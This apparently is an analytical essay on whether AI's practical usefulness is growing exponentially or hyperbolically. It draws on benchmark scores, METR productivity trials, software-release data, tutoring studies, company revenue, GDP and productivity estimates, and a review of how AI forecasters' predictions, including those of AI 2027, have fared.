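Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Better robots might take over the rewiring. The other two may depend on whether people accept a machine in the role, and better components don't guarantee that. Jones and Tonetti also list professional sport, where spectators pay to watch people compete. Such preferences could permanently leave some work to people even if AI could do everything. With an elasticity below 1, people would spend a growing share of their income on that work as everything else became cheap.

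## What the record of real-world use shows

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for, to find out how much work still needs people. The index is the share of projects on which an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When the paper appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026, compared with 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

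The best score therefore rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, doubling about every three months. It can't keep rising at that pace, even if AI keeps improving just as quickly, because two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent. A score with a maximum can't grow hyperbolically, because hyperbolic growth goes to infinity.

The amount of finished work for each hour of human effort has no such limit. As in the previous section, it depends on how fast the human share shrinks. If clients gave AI every project it could do well, and people did the rest, each hour of human work would go with 1.03 times as much finished work at a score of 2.5 per cent, and 1.7 times as much at 41.3 per cent. If the score gained another 39 points in the next 13 months, the multiple would rise to 5, then go to infinity about seven months later. If the share of failed projects instead fell by the same proportion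 as before, the multiple would grow exponentially and reach only 2.8 after 13 months. Best scores from two dates can't show which path AI is on. (The calculation leaves out the time spent on checking.)

Here too, the comparison depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored 17.9 per cent on the index, so one upgrade more than doubled the share of freelance projects done well. The same upgrade raised the score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, only from 83.5 to 89.3 per cent. But failures fell more on OSWorld, by 35 per cent, than on the freelance projects, where they fell by 29 per cent.

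### Programmers' time

Most people who use AI at work still do part of the job themselves, and METR has run randomised trials to measure how much time it saves them. In the first trial, in spring 2025, 16 experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. Each task would take an hour or two, and METR randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI on it. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them 20 per cent more productive.

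METR started a larger trial that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that AI now reduced task time by 18 per cent for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the new participants, the reduction was 4 per cent (interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase).

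At face value, the time returning programmers took with AI to do work that would take an hour without it fell from 71 minutes to 49. But by late 2025 many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for part of the time. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had not submitted some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another did none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

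METR (2026) thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimate, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. Such evidence will get weaker as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. One remedy METR proposed was to give everyone the same task. It did this in its November pilot, where people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Because both groups used AI, the pilot measured the gain from one model to the other, but not the gain over working without AI.

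Surveys can include workers who refuse to give up their AI tools. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work (METR, 2026). The median answers were that they worked three times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR suggests that people spend some of the saved time on things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive data display that a project doesn't much need.

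In the same survey, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. That is growth of 54 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the second, so even people who reported large gains expected growth to slow.

These answers may be very inaccurate. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. The programmers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had published the work, and METR was confident that both were exaggerating.

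In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated the speed-up from the latest model at up to 12 times, Infobae reports. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Estimates based on finished work have a related weakness. Epoch AI had language models judge how long contributions to OpenAI's Codex programming tool would have taken an engineer without AI. In spring 2025, 2 per cent of the days on which someone contributed involved more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure, rising to 8 per cent a year later. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. METR (2026) used a language model in the same way on 5,305 programming sessions by seven of its staff, and estimated time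 savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks for which they used AI.

### From code to software

Writing code faster is useful only if it leads to software that somebody wants. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much activity rose after programmers adopted each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

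| Stage of the work | Activity after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Seventeen times as much code led to 30 per cent more releases, because people still had to do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort was 0.25, lower than any of the values in the previous section.

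Comparing the successive tools also gives a rough idea of whether the gains are accelerating. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer raised them by another 71 per cent, and adding agents that work alone raised them by a further 17 per cent. The first two generations account for nearly all of the gain in releases. This looks like an acceleration followed by a slowdown, but programmers had had the least time to learn the newest agents.

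The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the Chrome extension store, and has changed little on SourceForge, a software download site. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be more valuable.

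A study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard fills part of that gap, using 300 million work events from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, the amount of code rose by 30 per cent, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, but the rate at which they completed planned features did not change significantly. The increase in code is far smaller than the one on GitHub, probably because it averages over everyone in a company, including people who rarely use agents.

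Reviewing became slower, with the time between submitting a change and merging it into the product rising by 49 per cent. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled. Companies moved more staff into reviewing, so some of the time saved on writing code went into checking it. Four in five companies used AI for some reviews by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23 per cent of the review comments. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), Chen and Stratton think much of the delay could disappear if AI's code got good enough to need less checking, though their data did not yet show this.

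### AI tutors

In education, how people use a tool can determine whether it is useful at all. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) describes one of them, in which eight weeks of lessons where teachers led the use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, with stronger students gaining most. That increase is more than a year of typical progress there, and would move an average student up to about the 60th percentile.

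In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the lessons alone. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course. That would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

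The trials used different products, students and subjects, so they can't isolate why their results differed. But a forecaster who multiplied a tutor's ability by the number of students with access to it would have been badly wrong about Tennessee, and would have predicted a gain at the university that saw a loss. A better model would not help students who never open it. Teachers could learn to get much more out of the same model, though, so usefulness can also rise quickly when capability doesn't.

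### Revenue

Revenue is a more direct sign of how much customers value AI. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue grew about 47 per cent in the latest quarter, down from about 144 per cent in the quarter before.

From these figures we can work out that revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. It had grown by an average of 84 per cent a quarter over the previous half-year, so an observer in the summer would have seen growth speeding up sharply, as a hyperbola requires. One quarter later, the doubling time had risen from a little over two months to more than five, and revenue had grown by less in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion.

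OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026 and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short time, and customers may have moved to a competitor instead of using less AI.

Revenue can also understate growth in use, because prices fall. Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less per token than Fable 5.1 did, so the same spending buys 25 per cent more text, and the text is probably better. But revenue can overstate usefulness, since a company that is only experimenting with AI pays the same price as one that profits from it. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate has fallen.

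OpenAI's internal use of coding agents has grown faster than its sales. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, up 62 per cent from September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. If that growth rate continued, use would double about every six weeks. However, these figures don't measure results, and the growth rate comes from comparing only two months.

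### Growth and productivity

AI has affected the American economy mainly through the construction of data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's large economic model to compare the economy with and without the building boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending on data centres had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP. About three-quarters of it went on imports, which do not count towards GDP, so the spending raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The stock market boom also raised GDP, by making people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total increase to 0.6 per cent.

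These gains come from spending on AI rather than from its use. Building a data centre adds to demand even if the centre later proves useless. Steady investment also does not keep raising the growth rate. If spending stays at the 1.6 per cent of GDP that Furman expects by the end of 2026, the effect of the data centres levels off at about 0.45 per cent of GDP by the end of 2028. The gains reverse if the boom ends.

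Ignoring this has led to much larger claims. Furman himself calculated in September 2025 that, without investment in data centres and related technology, growth in the first half of that year would have been only 0.1 per cent at an annual rate (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). His calculation removes all of that investment, including imports. Goldman Sachs economists later concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

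Economists look for evidence of usefulness in productivity, the output per hour of work. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026) reports Furman's estimate that American productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019. AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total, or roughly a thirtieth of the increase. In November Furman still described the signs of AI in the productivity figures as "debatable and not large".

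Others see even less. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from better technology, and that by 2026 companies were producing less from the same workers and equipment. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent growth of about 2.5 per cent does not look like a technology boom after adjusting for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment.

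Economists at the Federal Reserve view the record similarly but are more hopeful about the future. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that productivity mostly picked up before generative AI spread. They see some effects on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on overall employment. Most companies use AI lightly or not at all. They still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't reflect models released since then.

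Furman forecasts that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 per cent a year to around 2.5 per cent, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5 per cent and in 28 years at 2.5 per cent. This would be a great improvement, but growth would still be exponential rather than hyperbolic.

### Mathematics

The gap between AI's abilities and these figures is widest in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same year brought the Navier–Stokes solution, which Carollo and colleagues cite as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. Before their release, Anthropic's newest models took 30 hours to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and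 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Almost none of this appears in GDP. Mathematicians have already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof makes those theorems certain but doesn't immediately give engineers anything new to build. Its value may come decades later, from the methods in the proof or from work nobody has thought of yet.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because software can check a finished proof and no customer has to reorganise a business before using it. Success there is a poor guide to how quickly AI will take over work that lacks these advantages. The proofs also can't show whether progress is accelerating, because famous problems have no common unit of difficulty and so a doubling time can't be calculated from a list of them.

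### Gains that are hidden, late or still to come

People who expect hyperbolic growth can argue that the statistics miss much of AI's value. RAND points out that GDP largely leaves out what people gain from free services, including chatbots. But if the statistics missed half of AI's value every year, measured value and total value would still grow at the same rate. They would miss an acceleration only if the missing share grew. For example, if measured value rose by 50 per cent in a year while the missing share went from half to three-quarters, total value would triple. Something like this could be happening, but so far nobody has measured it.

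The gains may also come late. By Furman's account, perhaps a tenth of companies have worked out how to use AI and become much more productive, while most have hardly started. The rest are less productive for now because they are paying people to explore the technology, with few results so far. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, since productivity dips before it rises. Furman thinks companies would have a lot to gain even if the models stopped improving today. Productivity growth should rise as the other companies catch up, but only until they have caught up.

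A jump could come from AI research. During its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these obstacles changed several times. So much of its evidence is redacted that outsiders can't judge how likely a jump is.

A few years of modest productivity figures can't rule out a later acceleration. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth this year and its contribution doubles every year. After three years it adds 0.8 points, which economists would struggle to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. After six years it adds 6.4 points, and productivity is growing faster than it ever has in a modern rich country. Growth on this path is superexponential, though not hyperbolic. This year's figure would be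 the same if AI's contribution stayed at 0.1 points permanently.

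## How forecasters use the distinction and how their forecasts have fared

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates two predictions that people in the AI industry often get credit for together. The first is that AI will get much better very fast, and Hanania thinks those who made it were clearly right. The second is that AI will transform the world, and Hanania asks where the growth and the job losses are. Anyone who forecasts usefulness has to connect the two predictions.

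Some forecasters leave usefulness out and extrapolate a capability trend. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, a forecaster who later joined METR predicted the year's progress in software engineering. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that those forecasts already looked much too conservative by February. The choice of tasks can matter as much as the trend. The Redwood Research forecaster had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. If horizons double every four months, that error amounts to nine months of progress. On tasks picked at random from the AI companies' own work, horizons seemed to be only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

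Other forecasters predict usefulness directly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes LEAP, a survey panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Its members include AI experts and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. They forecast test scores, how much work people will do with AI, and how much AI companies will earn.

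The remaining option is to assume a conversion rate between capability and usefulness. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, does this using revenue as the measure of usefulness. Until August 2026, the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth a year. If the index rose twice as fast, revenue would grow a hundredfold a year, which is still exponential growth. Under this rule, revenue grows hyperbolically only if the index goes to infinity at a finite date.

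The rule ignores other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers. The group also expected growth to slow soon, so its central estimate was that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year. Over short periods, Anthropic's results fit the rule only loosely. At 15 points a year, the rule implies that revenue will grow by 78 per cent a quarter, but Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third. Over the two quarters it grew 3.6-fold, close to the 3.2-fold that the rule implies.

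People often make such a conversion without noticing. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would lose their profession within five years because computers would read scans better. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton gave two reasons why his prediction was wrong. The first was that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. If each radiologist can read twice as many scans and hospitals order twice as many, the hospitals need as many radiologists as before. The second was that he had based his picture of the job on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. By Hinton's count, about a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval in the United States, so his mistake was mostly about what hospitals would do with such systems.

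### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The table gives the main results and one from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
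| METR's 80 per cent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (surveyed researchers' median) | September 2026 |
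| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

Todd's forecasts for both tests in the table were more optimistic than most but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

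These errors can occur without hyperbolic growth. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one because, Todd explains, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Suppose the old doubling time was seven months and the new one is four. A forecaster who splits the difference at five and a half months expects tenfold growth over 18 months. If the faster exponential trend continues, growth is 23-fold, more than twice the forecast.

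Revenue can beat expectations while its percentage growth rate falls, but hyperbolic growth requires that rate to rise. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure at least five months early, yet Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may be too high. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's reported pace in November add up to about $118 billion a year.

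Todd's scoring is slightly biased towards finding that forecasts were too low, because many of them were for the end of 2026. By October, a score could already have passed a forecast, but it was too early to be sure that a score would fall short of one. The errors also aren't independent, since forecasters who didn't expect the faster trend to continue would be too low on several tests at once. But these problems can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath or the researchers' error of nearly 28 years on famous mathematical problems.

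Todd also expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, and so gave only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. The gap was much smaller than Todd thought. Forecasters did better on the economy than on capability, correctly expecting little effect on GDP or jobs, though perhaps partly because they expected weaker AI. If so, they underestimated both what AI could do and how long people would take to make use of it, and the two errors cancelled out.

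### Forecasts of a plateau

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher who studies mathematical theories of intelligence, bet Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* that METR's time horizons would level off before eight hours. Wyeth suspected that much recent progress was illusory because developers had fitted their models too closely to benchmarks, and he expected this to show up in METR's measurements. In February 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was well above eight hours. Wyeth conceded, and Kokotajlo asked for the money to go to the charity GiveDirectly.

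That estimate was imprecise, but METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview in May removed most of the doubt. The outcome is strong evidence against a plateau below eight hours, but it doesn't distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth, because both pass eight hours. With a steady four-month doubling time, a two-hour horizon reaches eight hours in eight months.

Wyeth had already accepted that AI companies could reliably turn money into capability, but still found agents of little use outside programming. After losing, Wyeth considered very short timelines more likely than not. This was a large change in Wyeth's view of capability, based mostly on evidence about capability.

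Thane Ruthenis's predictions of March 2025 are harder to score because they combine both subjects. Ruthenis was more optimistic about FrontierMath than Todd was, and mostly expected AI to beat it by the end of 2025. Ruthenis didn't think the test was very difficult and expected AI to improve on benchmarks without becoming much more useful. The best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 was 40 per cent.

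Ruthenis was wrong about mathematical research. *A Bear Case* predicted that longer reasoning would not lead AI to solve mathematics, and that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would prove misleading or cherry-picked. The proofs of 2026 contradict the second prediction. The essay also allowed that its other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics, but Ruthenis did not define "solved", so whether the proofs meet that condition is open to interpretation. AI has not answered every open question in mathematics, but it has gone far beyond what Ruthenis expected. A fair reading is that the condition has been met and the remaining predictions need a new defence.

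Ruthenis thought that rumours of tenfold gains in programmers' productivity were greatly overstated, and METR's later checks on people who claimed such gains support this. The central prediction, that language models will be useful tools in the 2030s but will not become general agents, is still open.

Taylor Lunt's predictions run to the end of 2027, so they have a year left. Lunt was right that AI would stay on task much longer. His predictions that people would broadly acknowledge a plateau in language models, and that AI would produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident, now look wrong. His prediction that AI would not be "meaningfully self-improving" also looks very doubtful, since METR tentatively credits AI with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

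Lunt's predictions about usefulness have done better. He expected AI to take large numbers of jobs only in a few fields, and so far it has had no large effect on employment. He also predicted that AI would make him less than 25 per cent more productive as a programmer. In METR's second trial, returning programmers took 18 per cent less time on tasks, which makes them 22 per cent faster. That is just within Lunt's limit, but the true gain was probably larger, and models have improved since. His prediction that AI will not substantially speed up software projects is still plausible, because the amount of code written on GitHub has grown greatly while the number of releases has risen only modestly.

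### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough dates to show how their views changed. The table gives their median forecasts for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

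| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Neither of them had a median of 2027 when the scenario came out. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started writing, and the group considered that year one of the most likely.

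In 2025, Lifland moved his dates later after corrections to the forecasting model and evidence that AI was slowing programmers down. In 2026, he moved them earlier because models had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon that AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one year. With a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

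The group also graded the scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent, and by August the range was 70 to 90 per cent. Revenue exceeded the prediction. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures. The speed-up of AI research, which matters most for the scenario's explosion, had lagged well behind the other measures.

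METR then reported on the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

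All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. With AI at that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. Such a large revision after one report suggests that the earlier forecasts were too confident, and the new ones could be too.

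### Less reliance on the hyperbola

In April 2025 Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that time horizons grow superexponentially, partly out of deference to people who disagreed. Lifland told AXRP that the figure had risen to about 90 per cent by August 2026.

Lifland's newer model, however, relates the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, and claims that each doubling requires a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the last. The strength of the effect varies widely. With steady growth in effective compute and a first doubling of four months, the 10 per cent shortening assumed in 2025 takes the horizon to infinity in 40 months. If each doubling is only 1 per cent shorter than the last, the horizon takes 33 years to reach infinity, and for most of the period that matters the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Lifland also expects the growth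 of computing power and research staff to slow within a few years unless AI takes over much of the work. This slowdown would make the doublings take longer.

Lifland said that this belief hardly depended on past data and came mostly from the argument that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. The belief is therefore hard to refute with a few more years of results, and recent fast progress adds little support for it.

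The group's forecasts came to depend less on superexponential growth even as Lifland grew more confident in it. The August update gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, because people disagreed too much about the shape of the time-horizon curve. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made these programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that automated coding would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. This simple version is exponential, but the full model grows faster than exponentially as AI gets close to automating the work.

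Several of the November calculations assume no further acceleration either. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks gives late 2027, and an exponential fitted to staff estimates of AI's speed-up gives mid-2028. The full model, which includes feedback from automation, gives an earlier date, February 2027, partly because it also starts from a higher level of research taste.

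If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, that will not show that growth was hyperbolic, because extrapolating a straight line gives nearly the same date. Arrival in 2029 would not rule out hyperbolic growth, which could still start later.

### Questions that would separate the claims

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for publishing a prediction but calls for more precision and for intermediate predictions. Forecasts of hyperbolic usefulness have the same weakness. Most questions panels now ask are about a level at a given date, such as a test score or a year's revenue, and an exponential and a hyperbola can both pass through the same point.

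A better question is whether each doubling of completed paid work takes less time than the last. Researchers could count the hours' worth of work that clients accept from AI without a person redoing it, then ask whether the fifth doubling will take less than 80 per cent as long as the first. It would take just as long under steady exponential growth, but 66 per cent as long if each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last. New customers could shorten the doublings for a while, so researchers would need to count work for existing customers separately and keep measuring after adoption levelled off.

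Conditional questions would separate forecasts of capability from forecasts of usefulness. A panel could ask how fast American productivity will grow in the three years after an AI agent first matches professionals on 80 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Two people who both expect slow economic growth might give very different answers if one thinks AI won't reach that score for decades and the other expects it next year but thinks companies will take a long time to respond. Their answers would show which of them expects capability to raise productivity slowly.

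METR found a single increase in Anthropic's pace. Forecasters could also predict whether the next year will bring another of similar size. Repeated increases would be evidence that the feedback is continuing, especially if the time between model generations also kept falling.

Lifland's account of time horizons offers a more specific test. If AI is acquiring general skills that work on tasks of any length, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. Lifland told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet.

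Forecasters could also predict how much revenue will grow as capability improves, by asking whether the next 15 points on Epoch AI's index will again multiply the leading company's revenue by ten. If the index rises faster but each point raises revenue by a smaller percentage, revenue could keep growing at the same rate even though capability has accelerated.
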